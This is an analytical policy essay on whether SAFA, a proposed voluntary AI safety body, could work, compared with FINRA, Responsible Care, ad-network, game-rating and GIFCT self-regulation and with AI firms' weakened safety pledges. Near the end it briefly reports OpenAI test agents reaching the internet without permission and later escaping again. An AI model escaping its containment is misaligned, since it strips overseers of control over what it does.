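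SAFA's founders have copied little of what makes FINRA strong. No law would require a reluctant developer such as Meta to join, and no agency would approve SAFA's rules or hear appeals. An expelled member could keep selling its models, and the founders have not said whether SAFA could impose fines. In July, when a federally backed body still seemed likely, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued that such design choices would determine whether the body worked.

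### The chemical industry's programme without penalties

In December 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable view of chemical companies, already only 30% in 1980, fell to 14% in 1990. The industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded with Responsible Care, a programme that had begun in Canada, and required every member to adopt it.

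Responsible Care had six codes with more than 100 management practices, on matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. But the codes didn't specify how much a company had to achieve. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction" of waste, and a company could arguably comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did so in the programme's first decade.

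King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether Responsible Care worked. They used the reports on toxic chemical releases that plants must send the government, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size and type. Between 130 and 160 of the companies were members of the programme.

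Large companies, well-known companies and companies that polluted more than others in the same line of business were more likely to join. In their main comparison, King and Lenox found that members then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when they compared each company only with its own past, but that method relies mainly on the few companies that joined or left after 1990, so it could easily miss a real effect. They found no evidence in either comparison that membership helped.

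The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise a large reduction while doing no better than companies outside the programme.

King and Lenox considered other explanations. Members may have reported their emissions more fully, which would make them look dirtier. Non-members also improved faster after 1990, perhaps because Responsible Care drew attention to them. If so, the programme did some good that a comparison between members and non-members would not show.

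### Later studies and outside certification

A company's reasons for joining can distort such comparisons. If companies join because they find it hard to cut pollution, they will improve slowly whatever the programme does. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) tried to correct for this with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. The method relied partly on pressures on a company's other plants. Trouble with regulators in New Jersey, for example, might lead a company to join Responsible Care without directly changing how its Louisiana plant operated.

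Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution was falling by about 4% a year across the sample, so this increase would cancel nearly four years of that decline. The size of the effect is uncertain, as an earlier version of the study, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, found no average change on most measures and an increase of 7 to 9% on some. Neither version found that members polluted less.

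Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, cite evidence that members had fewer accidents than comparable companies between 1988 and 2001. Estimates of the reduction range from 0.66 to 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, depending on the method. In their own analysis of 1995 to 2010, they found no such benefit, perhaps because other companies had caught up.

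They suggest that companies may follow safety rules out of self-interest. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its staff, while much of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours. On that reasoning, a voluntary AI body would work better against failures that hurt the developer, such as agents damaging its own systems, than against dangers that mainly affect other people.

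Outsiders soon found it hard to check what members were doing. In 1992 a campaign group telephoned 192 plants with nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. Fewer than 20 answered all nine. In 1996 the association introduced reviews by other companies, but these were not audits, and the reviewers did not look for violations of the law. When the group repeated its test in 1998, only a quarter of plants could or would provide the information.

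By 2002, only 25% of the programme's requirements went beyond government regulation, down from 87% in 1988, according to Quality Digest. In 2002 the association decided to require certification by independent auditors, starting in 2005.

The new audits seem to have made little difference. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants before and after the change and found no clear effect on emissions. An earlier version of the paper had suggested an improvement, but the published version does not support that. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) also found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants.

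One likely reason is that the auditors certified how companies managed safety and pollution, without requiring a specific level of safety or limiting pollution. A plant with excellent procedures could be certified even if its emissions had not fallen. SAFA also plans to certify auditors, and its program could have the same weakness if its standards only require developers to keep certain paperwork and don't set how safe a model has to be.

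### Why a label without penalties attracts the wrong companies

Suppose a safety label is worth $3 million a year to any company that has it. Meeting the standard costs a careful company $1 million and a careless one $5 million. If inspectors enforce the standard, the careful company gains $2 million by joining and the careless one would lose $2 million, so only the careful company joins. If nobody enforces it, the careless company can join, change nothing and gain $3 million. Customers then can't use the label to judge which company is safer.

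The companies with the worst reputations may value a self-regulation program's label most, which would explain why the chemical industry's Responsible Care program attracted so many heavy polluters. Economists call this adverse selection. A second problem, moral hazard, arises when a company makes less effort after joining because the label protects it from criticism. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses both problems, along with the temptation to let other members do the work.

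The label did benefit members. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that members had fewer planned government inspections than non-members. A weak programme can therefore do harm if officials trust it and inspect its members less.

Moral hazard is probably the greater danger for SAFA at first, because careless outsiders can't join until its three founders open the membership. If the White House or a large customer treated a SAFA certificate as proof of safety, the founders would face less scrutiny as soon as they received one. Adverse selection would become a bigger problem once other developers could join to get the same certificate.

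### What the stronger bodies have in common

| | INPO | FINRA | Responsible Care before 2005 | SAFA as planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a company stay out? | Hardly, because of insurance | No, if it deals with the public | Yes | Yes |
| Who checks members? | Peer inspectors and the NRC | FINRA's examiners and the SEC | Members themselves, with peer reviews from 1996 | Certified auditors, and possibly SAFA |
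| What can happen to a bad member? | Higher premiums, or a shutdown by the NRC | Fines or expulsion from the business | Expulsion from the association, in theory | Undecided |
| Which agency stands behind it? | NRC | SEC | None for its codes | None |

INPO and FINRA both make it very hard for members to leave, send inspectors to examine their records and operations, and work alongside an agency with legal power to act. INPO relies on secrecy, while FINRA relies partly on publicity. Utilities were seldom direct rivals, but brokerage firms compete fiercely, so competition alone doesn't rule out self-regulation if the law compels everyone to take part.

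James Ellis, who used to run INPO, adds that it works only on nuclear safety. The American Petroleum Institute, by contrast, wrote safety standards for oil companies but also lobbied against stricter rules for them. It spent years opposing a requirement for offshore safety management systems, which the government imposed only after the Deepwater Horizon explosion of 2010. SAFA's founders also lobby on AI bills, so they would need to keep that lobbying separate from SAFA.

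Andrew King gives a similar list, based on his research, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*. He argues that effective programmes are backed by pressure from outside groups or the threat of government regulation, judge compliance clearly and impartially, and give members a way to revise the rules. Antitrust law often limits how far competitors can punish one another, which makes it harder for an industry to put that pressure on its members without outside help.

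Three famous cases can't prove a general rule, especially when the two stronger bodies differ from the weak one in several ways. INPO might have worked because of the NRC, the insurer or the small number of utilities, and the industry's history gives no way to test each cause separately. The measures of success also differ, so a fall in radiation doses can't be compared with a fine for misleading investors.

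Evidence from other programmes is mixed too. Li and colleagues list studies in which companies that met ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management with outside audits, later polluted less. Studies of a voluntary government scheme to cut toxic emissions reached opposite conclusions about whether it worked. The best-supported finding covers only the chemical industry, where researchers compared thousands of plants inside and outside a programme without penalties and found no sign that it reduced members' pollution.

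## Self-regulation in online advertising, video games and social media

Technology companies have also set up bodies to regulate themselves, usually while lawmakers were threatening legislation. In some cases lawmakers later dropped the threat or carried it out, and the companies' response suggests how much their good behaviour had depended on the threat.

### Advertising networks and the opt-out

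In the late 1990s advertising networks began tracking people across websites with cookies, small files that a website stores in a visitor's browser. A network with ads on thousands of sites could recognise the same browser on each and choose ads to match its user's apparent interests. Privacy groups objected, and the FTC, which enforces consumer protection law as well as antitrust law, began to investigate.

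In 1999 several of these companies founded the Network Advertising Initiative (NAI) and sent the FTC proposed principles for NAI members. In July 2000 the FTC called these principles "a solid self-regulatory scheme" but still asked Congress for a law, according to *AdChoices Compliance with Online Behavioral Advertising Notice and Choice Requirements* (2011). The FTC worried that a voluntary scheme couldn't control bad actors, new companies or members that dropped out. Congress did not pass one.

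NAI members promised to tell people about the tracking and to let them opt out of ads based on it. To opt out, a user visited the NAI's website and ticked a box for each member. The member then stored a cookie in the user's browser recording the opt-out. But people who cared about privacy often deleted their cookies, which also deleted their opt-outs.

The FTC was right to worry about dropouts. The NAI shrank from 12 members in 2000 to two in 2002 and 2003, and had only five in 2007. World Privacy Forum's *The Network Advertising Initiative* adds that the NAI had associate members, which did not have to follow its principles. The threat of a law had faded by 2002, since a new FTC chairman had said in October 2001 that it was too soon for general legislation on online privacy. But the dot-com crash had also bankrupted many internet companies and pushed others to merge, so some members probably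 disappeared for reasons unrelated to regulation.

The public also learned less about complaints over time. TRUSTe, the company that handled complaints for the NAI, listed 30 about opt-out cookies in its report for March 2002. From 2005 it published only the total number of NAI privacy issues it had resolved, and by 2007 it no longer reported on the NAI separately.

Pam Dixon, who ran the World Privacy Forum, a campaign group, tested the Network Advertising Initiative's opt-out page on different computers, browsers and operating systems. Her report, *The Network Advertising Initiative* (Dixon, 2007), found that the page often failed to store the opt-out cookies, and concluded that the scheme had failed both to protect consumers and to regulate the industry. Dixon wanted stronger rules, but anyone with a computer could check her results by repeating the test.

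Pressure on the industry grew again around that time. The FTC held a public meeting on targeted advertising in November 2007, and in 2009 ten privacy and consumer groups proposed a new law (Adweek's *Pressure Mounts on Web Tracking*). The NAI extended its rules in 2008 to tracking methods other than ordinary cookies. Its members soon included Google, Yahoo, Microsoft and AOL, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Online behavioral advertising opt-out procedures misleading*. Dixon later praised the NAI's 2013 code.

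The 2011 compliance study found that most violations concerned a requirement to mark targeted ads with a link to more information and a way to opt out. The rules also let a member that honoured an opt-out keep collecting the person's data for other purposes. Members made their money from tracking, so they could most easily accept an opt-out that few people used and that let most data collection continue.

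Governments eventually wrote stronger rules. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018 and, together with older rules on cookies, generally requires websites to get consent before they track visitors for advertising. Since 2020 a California law has let people stop companies from selling their data. Companies must also obey a browser setting that sends an opt-out to every site, so users no longer need to know which companies belong to which association. In 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle claims that it had, among other things, ignored these opt-outs.

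Congress does not appear to have passed a general privacy law, 26 years after the FTC asked for one. The Center for Digital Democracy, another campaign group, mainly blames the delay on the industry's claims about self-regulation. That is hard to prove, because members of Congress have also disagreed about whether a federal law should override state ones. Still, the NAI's history supports the fear that legislators might treat SAFA as a reason not to act.

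### Video game ratings

In 1993 two US senators, Joseph Lieberman and Herb Kohl, held hearings on violent video games such as *Mortal Kombat*. They then proposed a federal commission that would step in if the industry didn't create its own rating system. The game companies' trade association founded the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) in 1994.

The publisher of a boxed game fills in a questionnaire and sends the ESRB a video of the game's most extreme content. Trained raters then choose a category, such as E for everyone, T for teenagers or M for people aged 17 and over. The ESRB can fine a publisher up to $1 million for hiding relevant content.

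Retailers and console makers put more pressure on game publishers than the fines of the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) do. No US law requires a rating, but Sony, Microsoft and Nintendo require one for games on their consoles, and most large retailers won't stock an unrated game. In 2005 players discovered a hidden sex scene in *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas*, which was rated M. The ESRB changed the rating to adults only, many big chains stopped selling the game, and the publisher cut its sales forecast.

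That case also exposed a weakness in the ESRB's review, which relied on what the publisher showed it. Outsiders caught the omission because they owned copies of the game and could search its code. Outsiders cannot search OpenAI's or Anthropic's closed models in the same way.

After the Columbine school shooting of 1999, the FTC started sending children aged 13 to 16 into shops to try to buy M-rated games without a parent. Retailers were "unpleasantly surprised" by the first results, according to Entertainment Merchants Association's *FTC Survey*. The FTC found a large improvement over the following years:

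| Survey | 2000 | 2001 | 2003 | 2005 | 2008 | 2009 | 2011 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children who managed to buy an M-rated game | 85% | 78% | 69% | 42% | 20% | 20% | 13% | 13% |

Most of the improvement came between 2003 and 2008, when politicians were threatening to act. The Los Angeles Times' *Survey: Fewer Kids Able to Buy Mature Games* reported that many state and federal lawmakers wanted to ban sales of violent games to minors. In 2008 two members of Congress proposed $5,000 penalties to enforce the ratings in shops, according to Kotaku's *FTC: It's Increasingly Difficult for Children to Buy M-Rated Games*.

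Large chains refused to sell to children more often than small shops did. In 2005 national sellers sold the game to 35% of the children, while regional and local sellers sold it to 63%. A chain can train all its staff and program its tills to prompt for a customer's age. Most of the big retailers also belonged to an ESRB council that sent its own undercover shoppers into stores twice a year.

The FTC published results for named chains, which gave each a reason to avoid coming last. In the 2008 survey, GameStop refused to sell the game to 94% of the children (FTC, 2008). A year later, Toys "R" Us sold it to 44% of them, far more than its main competitors (FTC, 2009).

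The threat of a ban largely disappeared in June 2011, when the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent games to children as a violation of free speech. In the FTC's 2013 survey, 13% of underage undercover shoppers were able to buy M-rated games, the same share as in early 2011. Shops may have needed pressure from legislators to start checking ages, but they kept checking after it eased. By then they had trained their staff, and parents could still complain. The FTC does not appear to have repeated the survey since, so it has not tested whether the results lasted as customers moved to downloads.

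Video games are easier to police than AI models because buyers can see the age rating and shops can refuse to sell the game. Refusing a 14-year-old loses the industry few sales, since a parent can buy the same game. AI developers mostly sell directly to customers, so there is usually no shop to turn a buyer away. Cloud companies also sell access to AI models and could decline to offer any model without a safety certificate, but the largest are Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which develop models themselves or have invested in companies that do.

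The ESRB has been more cautious about regulating loot boxes, the random prizes that many games sell and that earn publishers a lot of money. In 2017 the ESRB said it didn't consider them gambling, but in 2018 Belgium's gambling regulator decided that some were. The ESRB added a label for in-game purchases that year and one for random items in 2020, but did not restrict the sales.

### A shared list of terrorist content

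In June 2017 Facebook, Microsoft, YouTube and Twitter announced the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) (Stabile, 2025, *Platform Convergence and the Limits of Technical Solutions to Counter Online Hate*). They did so under pressure from American and European governments (Israel Hayom, 2024). After a gunman livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019, the companies turned GIFCT into an independent non-profit.

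GIFCT's main tool is a shared database of hashes, which are strings of numbers computed from files to identify them. When a member finds a terrorist video, it can add the video's hash to the database. Another member computes a hash for each new upload and looks for a match. If it finds one, its staff can review the video and decide whether to remove it. The companies never exchange the video itself or the name of the user who posted it.

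An ordinary hash changes completely if somebody alters a single pixel, so the database also uses perceptual hashes, which are similar when two files look alike, according to GIFCT's *Advances in Hashing for Counterterrorism*. Perceptual hashes need more computing power but can catch a video that somebody has cropped or compressed. Copies spread fast. Facebook removed 1.5 million copies of the Christchurch video in the first 24 hours.

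At the end of 2025 the database held about 2.4 million hashes for 408,000 distinct items, nearly all of them images and videos, according to GIFCT's annual report (2026). It had gained about 123,500 hashes in a year, but the number of distinct items was the same as in the report for 2024. Many of the new hashes may therefore represent variants of material the database already covered. GIFCT lists 23 services that use the database or are preparing to, including several owned by Meta.

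Members also alert one another when an attacker broadcasts violence online. GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026) counts 14 activations of this alert system that year. A member doesn't have to remove anything in response to an alert or a match. New Public's *The terrorism database big platforms rely on* criticises GIFCT for having no way to enforce removal and no standard for how fast it should happen. It also warns that companies can use membership as an excuse, claiming it proves they have met their responsibilities.

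### What outsiders can't see in the database

GIFCT publishes how many hashes it holds but does not appear to publish how many posts members remove because of them. A 2021 human rights assessment recommended developing measures of how members use the database. GIFCT (2022) listed this recommendation as a matter to consider further with its board and advisers.

Outsiders also can't tell how many entries are wrong. A news report or a video that documents a war crime may contain the same footage as propaganda. About 92% of the hashes are labeled by type of content, and three quarters of these labels are for glorifying terrorism, which takes more judgment to identify than a direct threat. Members can comment on one another's entries, but only about 2% of hashes have any feedback. Most of that feedback agrees with the original decision, though members may comment mainly on easy cases.

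Sharing hashes instead of pictures protects users' privacy but makes errors harder to find. Nobody can turn a hash back into a picture, so an auditor needs the original file. Members delete the originals when their retention periods end, and some then remove the hashes too. If a hash stays in place, other companies may keep matching content against it even though nobody can check the decision behind it. SAFA would have a similar problem if it stored dangerous prompts as fingerprints and its members deleted the prompts.

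Researchers from START, a terrorism research centre, reviewed GIFCT's hash-sharing database with members and outside experts in 2024. GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review* says the researchers recommended ways to make the database more transparent and accurate, and that GIFCT would adopt recommendations during 2025. At the end of 2025, the share of hashes with feedback was still about 2%.

There are some good reasons for secrecy. BSR, a consultancy that advises companies on human rights, warns that disclosing details of a similar scheme, which technology companies use against child abuse, could help criminals avoid detection. It adds that transparency could expose companies to legal scrutiny and discourage them from taking part. But GIFCT could publish the number of matches and the results of a random check without helping terrorists.

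### Who runs the forum

Meta, Microsoft and YouTube have permanent seats on GIFCT's board, and members elect up to two other companies each year. Governments and civil society groups only advise. The Final Boss newsletter's *Inside the Decline of GIFCT* reports that the board rejected an earlier application from TikTok even though TikTok had completed the required training. If that is right, TikTok's competitors kept a safety tool from one of the world's largest video services. GIFCT admitted TikTok in 2025.

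The same year, X, formerly Twitter, left GIFCT, which it had helped to found, to concentrate on its own safety work. Its departure followed unrest within the forum over its place on the board and Hamas posts on its service. X faced no penalty for leaving.

GIFCT nevertheless grew from 33 members at the end of 2024 to 44 in November 2026, when it planned to add another elected seat to its board (GIFCT 2026). It made membership fees compulsory in 2025 and collected about $3.8 million in contributions that year. Anthropic was among the companies that joined in 2025. European law has meanwhile overtaken part of GIFCT's work. Since June 2022, platforms in the EU have had to remove terrorist content within an hour of an official order.

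### The European disinformation code

The EU has gone further in turning a voluntary scheme into law. Technology companies first signed its Code of Practice on Disinformation in 2018 and revised it in 2022, according to EDMO's *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025). The code's 128 measures cover matters such as fact-checking, political advertising and researchers' access to data (Agence Europe's *Major platforms scale back their fact-checking commitments under European Code of Practice*). Large platforms write their own progress reports twice a year, so researchers can compare what the platforms promised with what they say they have done.

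Twitter, now X, withdrew from the EU's disinformation code in May 2023. That December the EU began investigating it under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to reduce serious risks to society whether or not they have signed the code (Courthouse News' *Facebook, TikTok harden EU commitment to tackle disinformation* (2025)). In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the act for misleading verification badges and for failing to give the public and researchers enough access to data.

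The code's other big signatories asked the Commission in January 2025 to recognise it under the act, and it took effect as an official code of conduct on 1 July. Signing is still voluntary, but full adherence can now count as an appropriate way to reduce risk under the act, according to EUbusiness. Independent auditors must check each year whether the largest platforms keep their commitments.

Just before this change, the platforms cut their commitments by 31%, according to Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation*. Microsoft dropped all of its fact-checking measures, saying they were disproportionate. Such cuts can make a company look more compliant. If a company fulfils 60 of its 100 commitments and then drops 31 of the 40 it was breaking, its compliance rate rises from 60% to 87% without any change to its service.

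EFCSN, a network of European fact-checkers, complains in *The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025) that some platforms ignored commitments for years and then formally abandoned them while still presenting themselves as signatories. Fact-checkers have a stake in this, because some platforms pay for their work. According to Digital Watch's *Digital Services Act disinformation signatories publish first 2026 reports* (2026), Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok were all still filing reports in early 2026.

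The signatories also had not finished working out how to measure the code's effect. The European Audiovisual Observatory (2025) reports that when the Commission approved the conversion, it told them to set up indicators to do so. An auditor can check whether a company kept its promises, but without such indicators it is hard to tell whether users saw less false information.

### Which of these would a frontier AI body resemble?

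| | Was there a credible threat of law? | Could outsiders measure compliance? | Did the rules cost members money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAI | Yes in 2000, less until about 2007, then yes again | Yes for opt-outs, hardly for data collection | Little while few people opted out |
| ESRB | Yes, until 2011 | Yes, with undercover shoppers | Some lost sales to children |
| GIFCT | Yes, especially in Europe | Hardly | Mainly fees and staff time |
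| EU disinformation code | Yes, and then an actual law | Partly, from companies' own reports | Yes, for measures such as fact-checking |
| SAFA as planned | Yes, but Congress may not act | Undecided | Yes, if testing delays a release |

The evidence of success is strongest for video game ratings, which combined a threat of legislation with a simple public test. A public test did less in advertising, where Dixon could show that opt-outs failed, but no shop could refuse to deal with a bad advertising network. The disinformation code shows that companies may drop expensive promises when a law is about to require that someone check them. These four cases are too few to show which factor matters most, and their measures of success differ.

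SAFA would most resemble GIFCT. A few dominant companies founded GIFCT under government pressure, kept permanent seats on its board and left each member to decide how to act on what it learned. GIFCT also handles information that can be dangerous to publish. SAFA could do similar work on jailbreaks, which every developer wants to stop. Google and Anthropic already know from the inside how GIFCT works.

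But GIFCT asks its members to remove videos that few advertisers want to appear beside. A rule that delayed a new AI model would reduce a developer's sales, much as an effective opt-out would deprive an advertising network of the data it sells. For rules of that kind, the NAI is a better guide than GIFCT to how SAFA's members might behave once Congress lost interest. Outsiders like Dixon could check the NAI's opt-out page, but they could repeat a developer's internal tests only if SAFA's charter let them.

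## How well AI companies have kept their voluntary safety promises

Researchers who can't repeat a developer's internal tests have mostly judged its safety promises by what it publishes. The leading developers have made several sets of promises since 2023:

| Promise | Date | Who made it | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Eight promises on testing, security and public information |
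| | September 2023 | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | Same promises |
| | July 2024 | Apple | Same promises |
| Companies' own safety frameworks | From September 2023 | Twelve developers by December 2025 | Which safeguards a model needs once it reaches a given level of danger |
| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | Publish a safety framework and keep to it |
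| White House accord | September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceXAI | Internal controls and outside audits |
| Dumfries House Principles | December 2026 | Companies including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI | Ten general principles |

The easiest promise to check is the one in the Seoul commitments to publish a safety framework by the February 2025 summit in France. Ten months after that deadline, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 developers that had published one, so at least eight of the 20 signatories had not, and they faced no penalty.

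Nobody could check the Dumfries House Principles in this way. King Charles brought AI companies together in Scotland in September 2026, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit, published the resulting principles on 4 December. Under them, developers are to make models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design", according to LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. It isn't clear that the companies signed anything. LaCasse calls them signatories, but the Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) describes them only as contributors and adds that the principles are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system.

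The White House accord is more specific, but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it only "morally binding".

### Scoring the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful study of any of these promises, and it covers the oldest set. It splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company limits which employees can access a model's trained parameters. A company got a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had kept that part of the promise. Two researchers scored each of the 480 answers separately and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

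The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple came last with 13%.

Companies did best on promises that required little sacrifice. All 16 described what their models could do, which also helps to sell the models. They did worst on protecting their models' parameters from theft, where 11 companies scored zero and the average score was about 17%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government.

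The companies' average score of 92% on labelling AI-generated images and sound is misleading, because half of them made no models that produce either and so had nothing to label.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) had the six highest scores, averaging 74% against 41% for the other ten companies. This gap is weak evidence that the FMF itself made a difference, because membership earned companies a point for sharing information about risks. The other ten also include companies that mainly build on other developers' models, for which some of the promises made little sense.

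The larger problem is that the study measures disclosure more than conduct. A company that follows 27 of the 30 practices but documents only 15 would score 50%, the same as a company that follows only 15 and documents them all. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the companies had promised to report publicly on only some of these matters, and that a company may have good reasons to hide how it protects its models. They also can't tell which practices a company would have adopted without the White House's involvement.

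### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more recent and relies more on judgement. The institute is the campaign group that organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause. For the July edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators within each area. They used evidence gathered up to 3 June, including a questionnaire that five of the companies answered.

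The previous edition, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), allows a rough comparison. The scale runs from 0 to 4.3:

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Grade in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D− |
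| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 1.17 | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 | F |

The letter grades make some changes look larger than they were. OpenAI's grade dropped from C+ to C because its score fell by 0.03, which could easily be due to the two new indicators or the new panel member.

The Hugging Face attack shows that such grades can reveal little about companies' conduct. OpenAI came first for risk assessment, partly because it tested for a broad range of dangers. When the institute stopped gathering evidence, OpenAI's staff had known for eight days that agents in a test had reached the internet without permission, but the public still did not know. Duball cites a later New York Times report that the company had ignored staff's security concerns months before the attack. The institute concedes that it can't verify companies' claims and often can't tell a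 secretive company from a careless one.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of the experts share its concerns. Two of the ten indicators for information sharing are whether a company answered the institute's questionnaire and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised.

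Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models, whose users can add the safety controls they need. The company also objected to "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else". Mistral has a commercial interest in that objection, but the objection applies to SAFA at least as well as to the index.

### How Anthropic rewrote its framework

The index's most serious finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or withdrawn promises to pause if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic's changes are the easiest to trace, because it publishes a log of them:

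| Date | What Anthropic changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes, but dropped a promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance | Mixed |
| May 2025 | Stopped requiring its current security standard to withstand sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| February 2026 | Replaced its unconditional promise to stop with more limited ones, and added regular public reports on risk | Looser on stopping, tighter on reporting |
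| April 2026 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of its directors, request outside reviews of those reports | Tighter |
| July 2026 | Limited the full reports to a group of at least 200 employees, but promised to disclose when it removes material from the public version | Mixed |

Anthropic made the May 2025 change in the same month that it first put that security standard into effect. It argued that the dangers in question didn't require protection against such insiders. That may be right, but a standard doesn't bind a company tightly if the company can redefine it just before having to meet it.

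The most important change came in February 2026, when Anthropic revised its safety policy. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

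Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations, roughly speaking models that could replace its own researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** It will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **All its relevant competitors are demonstrably safe.** It will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs, as far as it can tell.

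If Anthropic builds such a model while a competitor with weak safeguards is two months behind, neither promise applies, because Anthropic has no clear lead and its competitor isn't safe. A race would be most dangerous in this situation. Anthropic writes that it would still "strongly consider" pausing in cases like this, but it no longer promises to.

### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic's main reason for easing its safety restrictions is the collective action problem that also motivates SAFA. It adds that a careful developer that stopped development alone would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. An Anthropic executive told Time magazine that it didn't make sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

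Anthropic (2026) gives further reasons in its announcement of the new policy. It had hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

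It also thought one company might be unable to provide some of the promised safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND had concluded that nobody could yet protect a model from the most capable state hackers, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

These arguments are serious, but Anthropic could have foreseen most of them in 2023. It already had competitors, and it writes that it had expected some later safeguards to be difficult or impossible to achieve alone. It had hoped governments would be ready to help by the time it needed them.

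Critics think the old policy was worth little if Anthropic could drop it for these reasons. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. One critic in a LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* writes that Anthropic employees said more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Anthropic can answer that it had always called the policy a living document. But employees and customers who believed the policy was binding had relied on something the company could change with its own board's approval.

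Other developers have also made their promises depend on their rivals. In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself the right to adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI would have to announce the change and keep its protections stronger than the competitor's. Google DeepMind has extended its framework to cover manipulation, misaligned models and internal use, and Meta has described its risks in more detail, according to the Future of Life Institute. The frameworks therefore identify dangers more thoroughly than before, but they commit developers less firmly to stopping because of them.

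### When companies did hold back

Voluntary promises have still changed what some companies do. Anthropic says its policy led it to build better filters for dangerous questions about biology and chemistry. It switched on its stricter safeguards in May 2025 and says it has applied them as a precaution when it couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one.

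Companies have also delayed releases. Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model, which could find and exploit unknown software flaws, and did not release a successor with safeguards to the public until June 2026. The other clear case is OpenAI, which paused training for a second time in September after its agents escaped again.

In both cases the company stopped on its own because of a danger it had already seen. Mythos could have helped criminals attack Anthropic's own customers, and escaping agents could have damaged OpenAI's systems. Neither case shows that a company would pause for a less certain danger while a rival caught up.

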